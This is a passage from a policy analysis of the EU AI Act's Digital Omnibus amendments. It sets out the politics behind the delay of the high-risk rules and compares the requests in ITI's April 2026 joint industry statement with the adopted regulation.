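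Regnier based this refusal on the legal deadlines. The Commission could not change them without new legislation, and the GPAI rules were due to apply in four weeks. But he said the Commission was considering implementing the Code at the end of 2025. Another spokesperson said all options remained open for the planned simplification package. Pinsent Masons, citing a Politico interview with Virkkunen, reported that the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay the high-risk rules, depending partly on the standards.

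The EU's decision on whether to pause parts of the AI Act was delayed. On 3 September, *EU decision on pausing parts of AI Act pushed back* (Bertuzzi, 2025) attributed the delay to the slow creation of national authorities and a late AI strategy for industry.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on EU competitiveness, then backed a partial pause. At a Commission conference on 16 September, he said that the first rules had taken effect without major complications, and that the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines had clarified responsibilities. He wanted to pause only the high-risk stage, "until we better understand the drawbacks". His request was narrower than the chief executives', but more open-ended, because it did not set a fixed period or depend on the arrival of standards.

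Six days later Yvo Volman, a Commission official, told a parliamentary committee, "There is not going to be an overall moratorium on the AI Act." Euronews' *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (2025) presented this as a refusal, but Volman's statement left room for a partial delay. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) explains that in November the Commission proposed linking the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support, with a delay of up to 16 months. The proposal reversed Regnier's blanket refusal but was consistent with what Virkkunen had said in June.

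The official explanation for the delay is that the system for applying the Act was not ready. EPRS (2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reports that the Commission's consultations found that countries were late in choosing authorities and that standards, guidance and compliance tools for high-risk AI were missing. These problems had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

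Other accounts emphasise political pressure. Mukherjee and Meijer (2025) reported for Reuters that the proposed delay followed "Big Tech pushback". *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*, a Czech news article by Sedlák, credits the delay largely to the Czech Republic. The American government also applied pressure. It wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the draft Code, according to The Star's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* (2025), and President Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose laws targeted American technology companies.

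The choice of which rules to delay fits the official explanation better. The GPAI rules applied on time, although CCIA Europe, the US Chamber and the chief executives had wanted to postpone them. The Commission proposed its main delay for the high-risk rules, where the standards were missing. But this does not rule out lobbying. The high-risk deadline was also easier to change because it was a year away, and political pressure may have made the Commission more willing to propose a delay.

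## How did ITI respond to the Digital Omnibus, and which of its requests became law?

ITI's only known response to the Digital Omnibus on AI is a joint statement of 10 April 2026, which it signed with 14 other associations. The statement contained seven specific requests. The EU fully granted the request for fixed dates for the high-risk rules and partly granted three others. It refused the remaining three, two on labelling AI-generated content and one on registering AI systems.

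### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission presented its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) on 19 November 2025, as part of a wider package on digital rules. *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the proposal's changes to the AI Act as "narrowly scoped". Four of these changes mattered most to ITI's members.

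The first concerned the start of the high-risk rules, which would wait until the Commission had decided that enough support, such as harmonised standards, was available. The Annex III rules, for sensitive uses such as hiring, would start six months after that decision, and the Annex I rules, for AI in regulated products, twelve months after it. If the Commission made no decision in time, the Annex III rules would start anyway on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned, and the Annex I rules on 2 August 2028, 12 months later than planned. The rules could also have started before these fallback dates. If the Commission had decided on 1 February 2027 that enough support was available, a company selling hiring software would have had only until 1 August 2027 to comply.

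The second change was a grace period for labelling. Article 50(2) of the Act requires providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. According to the *Digital Omnibus Package Series* on the law firm Covington's blog, the Commission proposed giving providers until 2 February 2027 to comply, but only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

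The third change the Commission proposed would have ended a registration duty. A provider may judge that its system falls within a sensitive area in Annex III but poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Article 49(2) still requires the provider to register that system in an EU database.

Finally, the Commission wanted the AI Office to supervise AI systems built on their provider's own GPAI model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. A company with a chatbot based on its own model would then answer mainly to one regulator in Brussels instead of authorities in each member state.

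ITI is not known to have issued its own reaction in November 2025 or a position paper on the proposal. Two associations that later signed the April statement with ITI did respond. CCIA (2025) praised the Commission for "acknowledging the damage of regulatory overreach" but said significant gaps remained and urged lawmakers to move quickly. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) called the package "a strong first step" in its *Digital Omnibus*.

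### The joint statement of April 2026

By 10 April, the Parliament and the Council had both adopted their positions and were about to settle the final text. The 15 associations published BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) to influence that text. They welcomed the proposal, asked for a swift agreement and listed what they wanted it to include. The signatories included CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, AmCham EU and ACEA, the European carmakers' association. The statement doesn't show which requests ITI cared about most.

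Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union published the resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July. The table compares ITI's requests with the proposal and the adopted deal.

| Request of the 15 associations | Commission's proposal | May deal, as adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
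| Fixed dates for the high-risk rules | Dates depend on standards and other support, with final deadlines | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | Granted |
| Move all product laws in Section A of Annex I to Section B | No move | Only machinery moves | Partly granted |
| 12-month grace period for marking under Article 50(2) | Six months | Four months | Partly granted |
| Grace period for disclosure under Article 50(4) | None | None | Refused |
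| Grace period for new systems as well | None | None | Refused |
| No registration of systems judged not high-risk | No registration | Registration stays, with a shorter form | Refused |
| Ban "nudification" systems, consistently with existing guidelines | No ban | Ban, with no reference to the guidelines | Partly granted |

The only request that succeeded in full was for fixed dates. It was also the safest, because the Parliament and the member states already agreed on them, as the associations themselves noted.

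### Fixed dates for high-risk systems

Companies had complained for a year that the standards were late, but they rejected a timetable linked to the standards because nobody could plan around it. FEDIL, the Luxembourg industry federation, which did not sign the April statement, argued in its *Position paper Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that a framework dependent on uncertain standards "cannot provide the stability required for responsible innovation".

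Lawmakers fixed the start dates at the latest ones in the Commission's proposal. This gave companies certainty and the longest delay proposed. It also exposed them to a risk, because the rules will now start on those dates even if the standards are late again. A recital calls on the Commission to have the support ready "in due time", but the dates don't depend on it.

| Date | What applies under the amended Act |
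|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties under Article 50, including marking by newly launched generators |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking by generators that were on the market before 2 August 2026; the new bans on nudification and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for Annex I products; matching requirements for machinery |
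| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for systems intended for public authorities that were on the market before the rules began |

The new dates also give companies more time to bring products within the Act's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start. A system loses the exemption if its design later changes significantly. According to the amended recitals, once a company has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling others of the same design without meeting the new requirements. A private employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2029 that never had to meet them, provided that its developer launched it by 1 December 2027 and did not significantly change its design afterwards. In practice, most software changes often enough that the exemption may not last long.

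### DIGITALEUROPE's proposal for a separate law

Some industry groups wanted to handle the delay differently. On 12 March 2026, DIGITALEUROPE and 47 other organisations, many of them national technology associations and manufacturers' groups, published the *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). The statement asked the Parliament and the Council to request a separate law that would only postpone the deadlines. ITI did not sign it. ACEA was the only association to sign both this statement and the one in April.

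In 2025 the EU separated a delay of its sustainability reporting rules from the debate about their content, and the Parliament approved the delay about five weeks after the Commission proposed it. In February 2026 DIGITALEUROPE (2026) argued that doing the same for the AI Act would remove "artificial time pressure" and allow a proper discussion of whether the Act worked.

The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, only six days before the Annex III rules would have started. If the negotiations had failed in the summer, companies would have faced those rules without the standards. The April signatories accepted that risk when they asked for a quick deal on the whole package. Both institutions were ready to negotiate by then, so starting a second law might have added more delay than it avoided.

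The March statement dealt mainly with manufacturers subject to both product safety law and the AI Act, while the April statement gave more space to labelling, which matters to companies that offer generative AI. Both groups asked for the same change to Annex I.

### Product laws and Section B

Annex I of the AI Act divides EU product laws into two lists. Manufacturers of products under Section A must meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements directly, alongside the product law. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to products under Section B. Instead, the EU writes comparable requirements into the product law, and the sector's usual authorities enforce them.

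The Parliament wanted to move all of Section A into Section B, and the 15 associations supported this because it would avoid duplication. The final law moves only machinery and leaves eleven other laws in Section A, including those on toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices.

The change spares machinery manufacturers a second set of procedures, but they still have to make their AI systems safe in similar ways. For example, if a factory robot has an AI system that stops its arm when a person comes near, the robot's manufacturer will deal only with the machinery law. However, the Commission must add health and safety requirements to that law by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and give a consistent level of protection.

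Makers of other products got smaller concessions. The law narrows the definition of a "safety component", so an AI feature that only improves convenience or performance does not make a product high-risk, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also identify where product laws already give equivalent protection, and it may then limit the matching AI Act requirements.

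### Labelling AI-generated content

On labelling, the associations ended up with less than the Commission had first offered. They had asked negotiators to double the six-month grace period, and negotiators cut it to four. (The consultancy iason reported three months in its summary of the May deal, but the deadline in the Official Journal is 2 December 2026, four months after the duty began.)

Suppose one company launched an image generator in July 2026 and a competitor launched another in September. The adopted law gave the first company until 2 December 2026 to start marking its images, and required the second to mark them from the day of launch. The Commission's proposal would have given the first company until 2 February 2027 and would also have given the second no extra time.

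Under the associations' request, the July generator would have had until 2 August 2027. The September generator would also have had a 12-month grace period, but the statement does not specify whether it would have started in August 2026 or at launch.

The associations argued that the obligations were unclear while the AI Office was still preparing guidance and a code of practice on marking, and that this could delay new products. That was a fair complaint in April, and it applied equally to new and old systems. But there is a good reason to treat the two differently, because a company with a product already on the market has to change it without disrupting its customers, whereas one that launches later can build in marking from the start. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, reports that the Commission has since published guidelines and that a voluntary code now exists.

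The refusal to extend the grace period to Article 50(4) affected deployers, the organisations that use AI systems. Article 50(4) requires them to disclose deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. From August to December 2026, a business that published a deepfake made with the July generator therefore had to disclose this to its audience, even though the generator's developer did not yet have to mark the file.

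### Registration and the civil society objections

EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, campaigned with 60 other organisations against dropping the registration duty. In the post *Transparency isn't red tape, it's accountability*, it warned that providers could avoid registration by declaring that their systems were not high-risk. EDRi thought the change would weaken enforcement and fundamental rights, "all for €100 saving per company".

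The 15 associations defended the exemption in their April statement, saying it would reduce disproportionate burdens on companies and enforcement authorities while preserving the Act's risk-based approach. On this view, a duty designed for high-risk systems should not apply to other systems.

EDRi had the stronger case. If registration costs a company about €100, the burden is hard to call disproportionate. The argument that exempted systems pose little risk also assumes that providers have classified them correctly, and the register helps others check this. Without an entry, a regulator might not know that a company had exempted its own hiring tool.

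Lawmakers kept the duty to register, calling registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". But they removed the form's summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and its list of countries where the system is available. The provider must still name the legal exception it relies on and keep its full assessment, which authorities can request. The public will see that the provider has claimed an exception, but not the provider's reasons for claiming it.

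The deal restored the rule that companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias only when strictly necessary. However, the law extends this permission beyond providers of high-risk systems to other developers and to deployers. It also softens the duty on AI literacy, so companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it reaches a sufficient level.

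### The ban on nudification systems

Lawmakers added two bans to the Commission's proposal, one on AI systems that create sexual images of real people without their consent and one on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. The 15 associations "fully" supported the principle. Their only condition was consistency with the Commission's existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

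The adopted law does not mention those guidelines, but its wording addresses a likely concern of companies that offer general image generators. A provider breaks the ban if it designs a system for such images. It also breaks the ban if its system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them without significant technical modification and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this. A company with effective filters would not automatically be in breach if one user evaded them, but it must correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A user breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material.

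### The AI Office and reactions to the law

In its April statement, ITI made no request about the AI Office's new supervisory powers, although these may affect ITI's largest members more than some of the changes it did ask for. The final law gives the AI Office exclusive supervision of most AI systems developed by the company that made the underlying model, or by another company in the same group. National authorities still supervise AI in some areas, including regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts.

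A single regulator is simpler for a large developer, but the AI Office has considerable powers. It can inspect business premises, demand access to systems and impose fines. It can also impose penalty payments on a company that refuses to cooperate, of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay. Companies that build on someone else's model generally remain under national supervision, unless their system is part of a very large platform or search engine.

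The omnibus did not change the main duties of GPAI providers in Articles 53 and 55, but it removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity through an implementing act. Signing the Code of Practice gives ITI's members no more legal protection than it did before.

ITI is not known to have commented publicly on the May deal or the adopted law. Other reactions were mostly critical. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reported that industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. Raposo saw a missed opportunity to ease the high-risk requirements, which the law leaves largely unchanged except for machinery and some relief for smaller companies.
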